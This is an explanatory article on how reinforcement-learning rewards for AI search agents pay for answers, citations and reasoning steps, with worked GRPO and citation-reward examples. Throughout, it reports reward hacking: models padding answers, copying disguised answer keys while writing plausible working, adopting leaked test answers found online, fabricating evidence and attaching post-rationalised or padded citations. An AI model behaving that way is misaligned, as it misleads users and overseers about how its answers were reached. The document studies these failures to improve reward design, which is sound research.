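# Rewarding evidence, citations and reasoning steps instead of correct answers alone

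## What do answer-only, evidence and process rewards pay for?

A language model on its own answers questions from information stored in its parameters during training. That information stops at a cut-off date and has gaps, which the model can fill with false statements that sound as confident as its true ones. A search agent is a language model that can look things up. It writes a search query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these agents with retrieval-augmented generation, an older method in which the system fetches documents once and the model writes its answer from them. In a search agent, the model's output determines when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Many questions need this flexibility because the second query has to include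 a name that only the first result supplies.

Developers often teach this behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward commonly depends only on the final answer. Some researchers now reward supporting evidence or sound intermediate steps, either as well as the answer or instead of it, and others deduct points for claims that the evidence does not support.

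### One attempt, one update

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that later work most often uses as its baseline. The model is prompted to put its reasoning, search queries and answer in separate pairs of tags, and to write a query whenever it lacks knowledge. When the model closes a query, software pauses generation, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them into the text, and the model then continues writing. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The complete record of reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer is called a rollout.

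The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts those probabilities. This phase includes no examples of good searches, so the policy has to produce one by chance. When that search scores well, training makes similar searches more likely. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of the update because the policy didn't write them. When they included the passages, average accuracy over seven question sets fell from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent.

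A common method for turning scores into updates to the policy, the model being trained, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each attempt's score with those of other attempts at the same question.

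One update runs as follows. The policy attempts a question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ: five times in the experiments of Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 64 times in *DeepSeekMath*. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each one, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

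advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage means that the rollout scored higher, on average, than the other rollouts for the same prompt. The update makes the text the model wrote in that rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep these changes small, training clips how far any probability can move in one update and penalizes drift from the starting model.

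If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even when, as Jayadas and colleagues point out, all the answers were wrong. In the basic version, each token (a word or fragment of one) gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so a pointless search in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the query that found the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation also produces large advantages in groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because their standard deviation is small. One wrong answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about −3.75, compared with about −0.97 for a wrong answer in an evenly split group of sixteen.

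### The answer-only reward

*Search-R1* uses an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the final answer is the same string as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The usual alternative, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of words in common, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" fails an exact match unless the reference list includes that form. But the two answers share two words and have five in total, so the F1 is 4/5. Both rewards depend only on the final answer, so rollouts with the same answer get the same reward regardless of the quality of their research.

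Rewarding only the answer takes almost no computing power, because it means comparing two strings. It also needs no human and gives the same verdict every time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave another reason that strongly influenced later designers. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that grade steps, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the rest of training. Jin and colleagues cite the same considerations. Their best agent trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 43.1 per cent exact match, compared with 30.4 for the same family of models with a single round of retrieval. In late 2026, *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) still describes outcome rewards, typically exact match, as the way researchers train search policies.

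The result of a string comparison is hard to dispute, but a policy can still exploit it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that in preliminary runs, exact match led the policy to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. This can raise the reward only if the matching rule tolerates surrounding words. *ZeroSearch* therefore used F1, which lowers the score for every extra word. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) then found a different problem with F1. It gives zero to both a missing answer and a wrong one, and their policy gradually stopped answering at all. They fixed this by deducting 0.1 for a rollout without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer. Average exact match on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 39.1 to 42.9 per cent, slightly above the 42.2 per cent achieved by training on exact match.

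Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with F1 as the reward. Exact match was the worst of their three rewards under every random seed, even when they measured success by exact match. So the choice between two nearly identical string comparisons changed what the models did. The researchers' explanation is still tentative, and nobody can yet predict when the collapse will occur.

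### Paying for evidence and for steps

An evidence reward is given for retrieving or citing text that supports the answer or the claims in it. A passage supports a claim if someone who read only that passage would accept the claim as stated. The program, model or person that judges this is the evidence checker. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model as the checker. This model receives the agent's final response and the contents of the pages cited in it, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the cited text supports each condition in the question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that compares the retrieved passages with passages that the question's builders marked in advance as necessary. The agent is therefore rewarded for finding those passages whether or not its answer cites them.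 The two papers also use different formulas to turn the checker's judgement into a number.

A process reward scores intermediate steps, such as a search or a stretch of reasoning, so the checker needs access to those steps in the rollout. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, grade the connections between steps: whether a query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results properly, and whether the final reasoning supports the answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) explains that process rewards are appealing because feedback on steps can locate a mistake in the middle of an attempt that still reaches the right answer. Process and evidence rewards overlap. For example, Huang and colleagues use both when they assign credit for a newly found passage to the query that found it.

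Some rewards instead penalize false or unsupported statements. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a verifier model receives the prompt, the whole response and documents that a retriever has picked from a trusted collection for their similarity to the response. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Because the retriever supplies the documents, the response need not cite anything, and a claim passes if the documents don't address it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares this design with a finer-grained one, in which the verifier splits the response into single claims and looks for support for each. That version needs extra reward terms for detail and relevance, because otherwise the safest response is a very short one.

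GRPO can cancel out the size of a penalty. Yang and colleagues penalize a search agent for wrong answers and give it zero reward for refusing to answer an answerable question. They prove that when a group contains only wrong answers and such refusals, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size, so penalties of 0.1 and 10 produce the same update.

### Four rollouts of one question

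To compare the rewards, suppose a policy is asked, "Which scientist born in Warsaw won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences?" The question sets two conditions, the birthplace and the prizes, and the reference answer is Marie Curie. The policy produces four rollouts.

- Rollout A retrieves a page that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and another that records the physics prize of 1903 and the chemistry prize of 1911. It cites both and answers "Marie Curie".
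- Rollout B runs no search. It answers "Marie Curie" from memory and cites nothing.
- Rollout C retrieves and cites the page on the prizes, never looks up the birthplace, and answers "Marie Curie".
- Rollout D retrieves and cites a page that gives Joseph Rotblat's birthplace as Warsaw, and answers "Joseph Rotblat". Rotblat did win a Nobel Prize, but it was the Peace Prize.

| Rollout | Answer | Conditions with cited support | Answer-only reward | Reward minus mean (0.75) | Advantage |
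|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2 of 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| B | right | 0 of 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| C | right | 1 of 2 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| D | wrong | 1 of 2 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

Huang and colleagues use the sample formula, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 here. The population formula gives 0.43 and advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. With either formula, the update reinforces the careful attempt, the unsupported recollection and the half-checked answer by the same amount.

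The comparison between C and D is more troubling than the one between A and B. Both rollouts checked one condition and then answered, but the condition happened to single out the right person only in C. The same habit is therefore rewarded in C and penalized in D. More training on this question doesn't fix the problem. Once all four attempts end in "Marie Curie", every advantage is zero, so further attempts don't change the policy's mixture of research and recall.

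Rollouts like B occur in practice. *SOAR* (2026) documents a case in which Search-R1 reached the correct answer without retrieving the key evidence and made up evidence in its place. The whole rollout, including the made-up evidence, can earn a positive reward.

For someone who wanted only the name, B did the job with the least effort, as long as its memory was right. When the memory is wrong, the same habit produces a wrong answer with no page to check it against. This problem is less visible in mathematics, where answer-only training had its early successes. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) argues that faulty working in mathematics usually spoils the final result, so rewarding right answers should encourage sound working more strongly there than in other fields. On a question about a famous physicist, faulty working need not spoil the answer.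 An evidence bonus could put A ahead of B and C, provided the checker can tell them apart.

### Gaming

Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy that training optimises. The two tend to rise together early in training, but can diverge under further optimisation. Some definitions require true performance to fall. The wider definition above is more useful for evidence rewards, because a needless citation can raise the reward without making the answer better or worse.

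By that measure, whether B and C count as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) argue that checking only the answer underspecifies the goal, because the true reward would also require a complete and sound process. They trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts included the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy the number while writing out plausible working, and failed when the researchers replaced it with a wrong one.

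Grading the evidence as well closes part of that gap, but it relies on a checker that can be wrong or can measure something slightly different from what matters. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that depends almost entirely on how many claims a response makes and how many of them have support. A true claim unrelated to the prompt adds as much to the reward as a relevant one, so a model can increase its reward by padding a biography with true but irrelevant claims, even if the checker judges every claim correctly.

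The same risk applies to the Curie question. Under a reward for cited support, a policy that used to answer from memory can raise its score by searching before it answers, or by keeping the remembered answer and attaching a page that the checker will accept. The second is known as post-rationalisation. The final text may look identical in both cases. Only the training experiments can show which behaviour a given reward teaches, and how often.

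## What does an answer-only reward fail to teach?

A model can answer correctly despite several faults. It may have reasoned invalidly, for example by guessing and noticing that the guess fits. It may have failed to check some of the question's conditions, as rollout C did with Marie Curie's birthplace. It may cite a page that did not influence the answer. Researchers have measured each of these faults in working models, but they have much less evidence about whether answer-only training causes any of them.

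### Invalid routes

Models use invalid methods even when they have nothing to search. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined how eleven models solved problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry by written reasoning alone. They define a shortcut as a solution with a correct answer in which the model replaced an essential step with a strategy that experts would not accept for that problem. To count as a shortcut, the strategy must replace a central step rather than supply an incidental value, and it must bypass the skill that the problem tests, which a valid but unusual method does not. The reasoning must also fail to establish the answer, for instance because it shows only that one candidate fits some of the conditions.

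Testing a candidate answer can be sound in one solution and a shortcut in another, depending on whether the solution also rules out the alternatives. One model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched and stopped, without calculating the figures for the carbonate (87 per cent) or the nitrate (77 per cent). In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

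To count shortcuts, Ren and colleagues built a detector from three language models that vote on each solution. The models are given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. If one of them wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must flag it. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each, and the detector's verdict matched theirs on 75.4 per cent. It found 61.2 per cent of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and flagged 17 per cent of the solutions they considered clean. The researchers therefore treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds. The sample deliberately included extra suspicious solutions, so the detector's error rates on it don't carry over directly to the full collection. But when the researchers corrected for this, using an earlier version of the detector, the estimated shortcut rates rose in all three subjects.

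The detector flagged 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 per cent of those to competition problems and 37.4 per cent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-level questions. These figures include flagged solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, the share of shortcuts on the two harder sets ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Part of the rise with difficulty occurs because only leading models attempted the easy problems. With just the strongest current version of each model family, the rates still rise, from 2.2 to 16.1 to 26.3 per cent.

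A further experiment suggests that the models often had no better method available. The researchers told three of them to derive their answers properly or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest wording, the models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, although the instruction also prevented some correct, properly derived answers.

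Checking each step for mistakes doesn't solve this. Every step of a numerical search can be correct even if the problem called for a proof. When Ren and colleagues used an ordinary step checker to look for shortcuts in correct solutions, only about 42 per cent of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts. It also flagged 53 per cent of the solutions without shortcuts, usually for small local errors. A process reward built on such a checker would penalize many legitimate solutions and miss some shortcuts.

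The researchers conjecture that reinforcement learning is the cause. If a reward depends only on the final answer, a guess that survives a quick check will sometimes earn a point, while an admission of failure never will. The argument is plausible, but they ran no training experiment to test it, and their comparison of successive model versions gives it little support. The rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent over three versions of Gemini Pro. In Claude Opus it fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent and then rose to 35.2 per cent in version 4.8. These versions differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the trend can't show whether reinforcement learning is the cause.

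### Agents that find the answer key

A search agent can also reach an answer invalidly by finding a web page that contains the test question and its answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six sets of medical questions, mainly with an open agent called Tongyi DeepResearch. In one run, the agent came across the answer to its exam question on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the page's answer.

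The researchers found that pages containing the answer reliably helped the agent, while weaker leaks, such as search results pointing to a copy of the test or pages with only the question's text, did not. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's provisional answer was right 19 per cent of the time before it read a page with the answer and 79 per cent just after. This exaggerates the jump, because the first figure counts having no provisional answer yet as wrong. The effect on overall scores was much smaller, at most 4 per cent by the researchers' estimate, which assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, MedQA, but it scored 97 per cent with search switched off and 99 per cent with it on, so the leaks can explain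 little of its success.

BrowseComp, a widely used test for search agents, describes an obscure target through several indirect clues. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five open agents on it and found that between 2.1 and 11.2 per cent of runs reached material from the test. They then blocked the relevant sites and search terms. Overall accuracy fell from 63.4 to 58.3 per cent for Agents-A1, the worst-affected agent, and by 0.1 to 2.7 points for the other four. In the runs where Agents-A1 had found a leak, blocking lowered its accuracy from 91.6 to 46.5 per cent, so it could still answer nearly half of those questions without the leaked material.

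Anthropic reports a similar episode in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. An improved detection system flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had answered through what Anthropic calls "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The detection system also found three more cases in the single-agent results, and Anthropic simply marked those answers as wrong.

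All these cases come from evaluations, and none shows that training taught an agent to look for answer keys. *Search-R1*, for example, trained its agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where answer keys are unlikely to turn up. But an agent that trains on the live web could find them, and an answer-only reward would then reinforce copying as strongly as research. Rewarding evidence wouldn't necessarily help, because a page that contains the question and its answer does support that answer. Blocking such pages, as Pang and colleagues did, deals with the problem more directly.

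### Conditions left unchecked

An agent can also answer correctly from memory, without finding a leaked page. With no retrieval, GPT-5.5 correctly answered up to 28 per cent of the BrowseComp questions that Pang and colleagues gave it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports 44.5 per cent for MiniMax M2.5, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. When agents had a search tool, more than half of their queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page, so agents were often searching to test a guess. To limit the help from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2 per cent on these. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for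 both.

In another experiment, they took a searchable collection and removed every document that supported the right answer. On average, models solved 26.1 per cent of the questions with no tools but only 6.2 per cent when they searched this depleted collection. Evidently the agents don't rely only on memory when they search. The agents often gave up a correct guess when they failed to confirm it, or followed a misleading document to a different answer.

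Guessing first is a legitimate method if the check that follows is thorough enough, and *FORT-Searcher* (2026) provides a way to define "enough". Let C be the full set of conditions in a question, and let Ans(P) be the set of answers that satisfy every condition in a subset P. A question with a single right answer y* has Ans(C) = {y*}. A smaller subset P is identifying if Ans(P) is also {y*}. Once an agent has evidence for an identifying subset, the remaining conditions can't change the answer.

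In the Curie question, Curie can be identified from her prizes in two sciences but not from her birthplace, so rollout C skipped a redundant condition and rollout D skipped the decisive one. An agent can tell these cases apart only if it knows whether anyone else satisfies the conditions it has checked, and an answer-only reward doesn't depend on that knowledge. If the training questions contain many redundant clues, partial checking will usually earn the reward. The habit is riskier with real users, whose questions may contain mistakes. If someone asked about a double laureate born in Kraków, an agent like C would give the right name without pointing out that the birthplace was wrong.

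*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,350 runs by five agents into graphs to see which conditions the agents really use. Each query is a point, with an arrow to any later query, or to the final answer, that drew on what it retrieved. For BrowseComp, the researchers compared two measures of whether a run had covered a condition. The lenient measure accepted a mention in any query, while the strict one counted only conditions used on the longest chain of evidence leading to the answer. A correct run scored higher than an incorrect one from the same agent with probability 0.459 on the lenient measure and 0.764 on the strict one, where 0.5 is chance. A condition's appearance only in an abandoned side search is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the answer is right.

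A fuller score, which also accounts for the shape of the evidence and for unsupported recollection, reached 0.840 to 0.856 on the three test sets. This partly supports answer-only rewards, because if well-supported answers are more often right, rewarding right answers should favour good support on average. The argument is weakest where the model's memory is good, because unsupported answers are often right there too. Sang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which answer-only rewards led agents to skip retrieval and repeat queries.

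The link between support and correctness is also far from perfect. Sang and colleagues audited 100 runs in which the two disagreed, and 68 had a well-organized trail of evidence but a wrong answer. In one, the agent assumed without evidence that the clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars, and kept collecting material about him even though facts it had retrieved contradicted the question. The run scored well because its queries used the question's conditions, and the score doesn't require the retrieved pages to confirm them. The other 32 runs had a poor trail but a right answer. Some of these agents had searched far more than necessary, and a smaller group had relied on a memory that happened to be correct.

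### Citations that had no influence

Even when an answer has a supporting citation for every condition, the model may not have used the cited pages to produce it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. Because their definition of faithfulness includes support, it is clearer to use the word for the causal part alone and to judge support separately.

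In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital and retrieves one document that says it is Berlin and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. The model might take the answer from the first document and cite it. Or it might post-rationalize, starting from an answer it already knows and citing the same document because it matches. The text is the same either way, so a reader can't tell which happened, but a reader can see that a citation to the nightlife document is wrong.

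How a model reached an answer matters even when its source supports that answer. Wallat and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine the documents are complex, so support is hard to judge, and readers may trust an answer because they believe the model worked from its sources. It also matters when training a search agent, because a model that settles on its answer first has learned to find pages that agree with it, and it can do the same for a wrong answer.

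Post-rationalization can't be detected from the finished text, so Wallat and colleagues tested for it with an experiment. They copied a few words from a model's answer into a document the model had not cited, then asked the question again. The added words provide no evidence, so a model that cites documents for their content should not switch to the altered one. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. Among answers that repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time when the document was random and 57 per cent when it was relevant.

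### Answer-trained agents and their base model

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) used this probe to compare a base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The first two learned from rewards for the final answer. R-Search also received credit for steps in its search, so its training wasn't purely answer-only.

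Each model received a question and five retrieved passages, with instructions to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a cited sentence, appended them to a passage the answer had not cited, and ran the same model again with the original source still in place. In one case, the base model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

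To isolate the effect of the added words, the two researchers subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, words added) − P(cites the passage, words absent)

In the main version of the probe, the second term is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original input and the models were set to give the same output for the same input, so the original citation returns. A different version shows why the control matters. The researchers added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then looked for a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer. The base model cited the passage in 79 to 90 per cent of cases with the added words and in 100 per cent without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

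The main version gave these attributable rates, as percentages of cited statements:

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, the base model moved its citation to the altered passage for about one statement in seven. The base model had no search training, so that training can't have created this behavior. The agents' rates were similar. Of the twelve comparisons between an agent and the base model, only R-Search on RAGTruth showed a statistically significant difference, a worsening of 3.0 points. These results fit the three training schemes, none of which made the reward depend on whether a citation matched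 the passage behind the sentence, so a misplaced citation didn't lower an agent's reward.

The results rule out a large improvement on the Wikipedia-based questions, but the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. That is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so they might not have detected a reduction of a third.

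Every model also worked from the same five passages, and the agents could not run searches. This keeps differences in search skill out of the comparison, but it means the agents were not doing the task they were trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Its citations might be better or worse when it chooses its own pages.

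A moved citation is also somewhat ambiguous, because once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following, if clumsily, the instruction to answer from the passages. The probe shows that a citation can follow matching words while the answer stays the same, but it doesn't show that the model had decided on its answer beforehand. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and have not checked the flagged cases by hand. They also point out that the agents differ from the base model in training data as well as in reinforcement learning. Separating the two effects would require training the same base model on the same data without reinforcement learning and running the probe again.

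## How is a citation turned into a reward?

None of Khan and Bhuyan's search agents had been rewarded for citing the right passage. To reward citations, a designer has to turn prose with references into a single number, thousands of times. Most designs do this in four stages. Software splits the answer into claims and looks up the sources cited for each one. An evidence checker then judges whether the sources support the claim, and a formula combines the judgements into a score.

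### People as the checker

The first systems of this kind relied on human judgement. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web, save extracts and write an answer that cites them. People compared pairs of answers with their references, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The researchers required references because it is much easier to judge whether given sources support a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true. Raters also agree more often when they follow a clear procedure.

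*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with one quotation. The model writes its answer, then the title of a document, then the quotation. While it is quoting, software restricts it to text from the retrieved document, so it can't invent a quotation. The model may still choose a quotation to justify an answer it reached some other way, and the researchers don't claim that the quotation explains the answer.

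Raters decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. An answer counted as supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs learned to imitate these judgements. Like the raters, it received the quotation without the rest of the document.

Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers that were both plausible and supported from 50.4 to 60.9 per cent on a small set of factual questions, and from 36.4 to 46.3 per cent on questions that needed an explanation. A simpler method reached 80 per cent on the factual questions by having the version without reinforcement learning write 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. Nakano and colleagues also found that picking the best of many answers beat reinforcement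 learning. They suggest several reasons, including that reinforcement learning more easily leads to gaming of the reward model.

### Where the four stages go wrong

Each GopherCite answer was short enough to treat as one claim. A research report may contain dozens, and splitting it into separate claims is error-prone. "She won it again in 1911" is unclear without the sentence before it, and when a sentence states two facts, its citation may support only one. The software must also collect claims without citations, or an agent could raise its score by removing the citations from its weakest claims.

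The next stage fails if the reference doesn't exist, or if it leads to a long page in which the checker can't find the relevant lines. Short extracts solve the second problem but remove context. An extract may omit the sentence showing that the passage is satire, or that its author goes on to reject the view it describes.

Most recent systems use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim, but the model can mistake a shared topic for support. Its instructions can also be lenient. In one evaluation of the agent DR Tulu, the judge was instructed to accept a source when only its title was available, as long as the title suggested that the source was relevant. Such leniency matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy can learn which unsupported claims the judge accepts.

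The last stage usually combines citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of claims needing support that get it from their cited sources. Precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A missing citation lowers recall and a needless one lowers precision, so a score that includes both should discourage padding, though this depends on how the designer calculates precision.

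### DR Tulu's citation reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long reports with citations. Most of its reward comes from a language model that grades the reports against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the rest includes a citation reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) follow this design, giving the rubric half of the total weight and citations a fifth.

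Every snippet that DR Tulu retrieves has an ID, and the agent cites a snippet by putting its ID in a tag around the claim. The first part of the citation reward is the share of distinct cited IDs that match a real snippet. This part is zero if the agent cites nothing.

The second part scores each claim. Software joins all the snippets cited for a claim into one text, and a language model judges that text twice. For recall, it gives 1 if the text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For precision, it gives 1 if the text is relevant to the claim and 0 if not. A claim without citations gets a precision of 1, and a recall of 1 or 0 depending on whether the judge thinks it could do without a citation. The two numbers combine into an F1:

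claim's F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

If both are zero, so is the F1. The formula then averages over the claims and adds the first part:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that are real

Suppose that an agent has retrieved six snippets. Snippet 1 gives Marie Curie's birthplace, and snippet 2 describes her physics prize of 1903. Snippet 3 describes her chemistry prize of 1911 and adds that nobody else has won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. Snippet 4 gives the year of her death. Snippets 5 and 6 are about Warsaw's trams. The agent writes four claims, all true:

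| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | snippet 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911 | snippet 2, which covers only the first | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Nobody else has won Nobel Prizes in two sciences | snippet 9, which doesn't exist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She died in 1934 | none, though the judge wants one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

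The average F1 is 0.42. Two of the three cited IDs are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.67, or about 0.52.

Now suppose the agent keeps the same four sentences but cites all six snippets after each one. The judge reads the six as one text, which fully supports every claim and is relevant despite the material about trams. Every recall and precision is 1, every ID is real, and the reward rises to 1. An agent that matched each claim to the right snippets would also get 1, so GRPO would give both rollouts the same advantage. Yet a reader of the padded answer would have to search six sources to check any one claim.

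A stricter formula would judge each citation separately. Only 5 of the padded answer's 24 citations help support their claims. If precision were the share of useful citations for each claim, the padded answer would score about 0.60 and the careful one would still score 1.

In DR Tulu's version, the precision term has almost no effect on the score. If the cited text gives no support, recall is zero, so F1 is zero whatever the precision. If the text gives some support, it must also be relevant, so precision is 1. Precision can change the score only if the judge inconsistently rates a text as both supportive and irrelevant. The recall term is therefore what stops an agent from citing pages irrelevant to its claim.

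The formula has two more weaknesses. An answer whose only citation is a real but irrelevant snippet gets the full 0.4 for using real IDs. A sentence too bland to need a citation also counts as a perfect claim, so adding four such sentences to the first answer above would raise its reward from 0.52 to 0.69.

DR Tulu's other rewards may close some of these gaps. During training, a language model compares the agent's attempts and writes new rubric criteria, including negative ones for undesirable behavior it finds in them. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence always has support. Other designers deduct points for redundant citations or require the citations to form a connected chain. Where an exact standard of correctness exists, researchers can measure how much padding a checker accepts.

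### Comparing citations with a gold set

A designer can also do without a judge. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, train agents to check facts. The agent receives a claim, searches up to three times and returns a label (support, refute or not enough information) with a list of the passages it relied on. The training data already includes the correct label and a gold set, the passages that annotators marked as the evidence for it. A program compares the two lists:

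evidence reward = passages on both lists ÷ passages on either list

This ratio, called intersection over union, reaches 1 only if the agent lists every gold passage and nothing else. The correct label earns up to 2 points and correct formatting earns 1, so the maximum total reward is 4.

The label points also depend on the evidence. He and colleagues wanted to discourage an agent from answering "support" after checking only part of a claim, as rollout C did with Curie's prizes. They multiply the label points by a "validity weight", which is 1 if the agent listed all the gold passages, 0.5 if it listed more than half and 0 otherwise. Claims whose correct label is "not enough information" are exempt because they often have no clear evidence.

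With three gold passages and a correct label, the total reward works out as follows:

| Passages the agent lists | Evidence reward | Label points | Total with formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three gold passages | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| all three and nine others | 0.25 | 2 | 3.25 |
| two gold passages | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| one gold passage | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 |

Padding now lowers the reward, which it doesn't under DR Tulu's formula. But the validity weight ignores superfluous passages, so listing twelve passages that include all the evidence earns more than listing two correct ones and leaving some evidence out. An agent that isn't sure which passage it is missing therefore benefits from listing everything it has found.

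A reward based on a gold set is much harder to manipulate than a judge's score. The program compares IDs, so persuasive wording has no effect, and a passage that merely sounds relevant earns nothing. The drawback is that someone has to mark the evidence for every training question, and the marking is never complete. If the gold set contains one page that gives Curie's birthplace and the agent cites another, equally good page, the program counts both a missed citation and a superfluous one. On the open web, where hundreds of pages state the same fact, most good citations would be counted as wrong.

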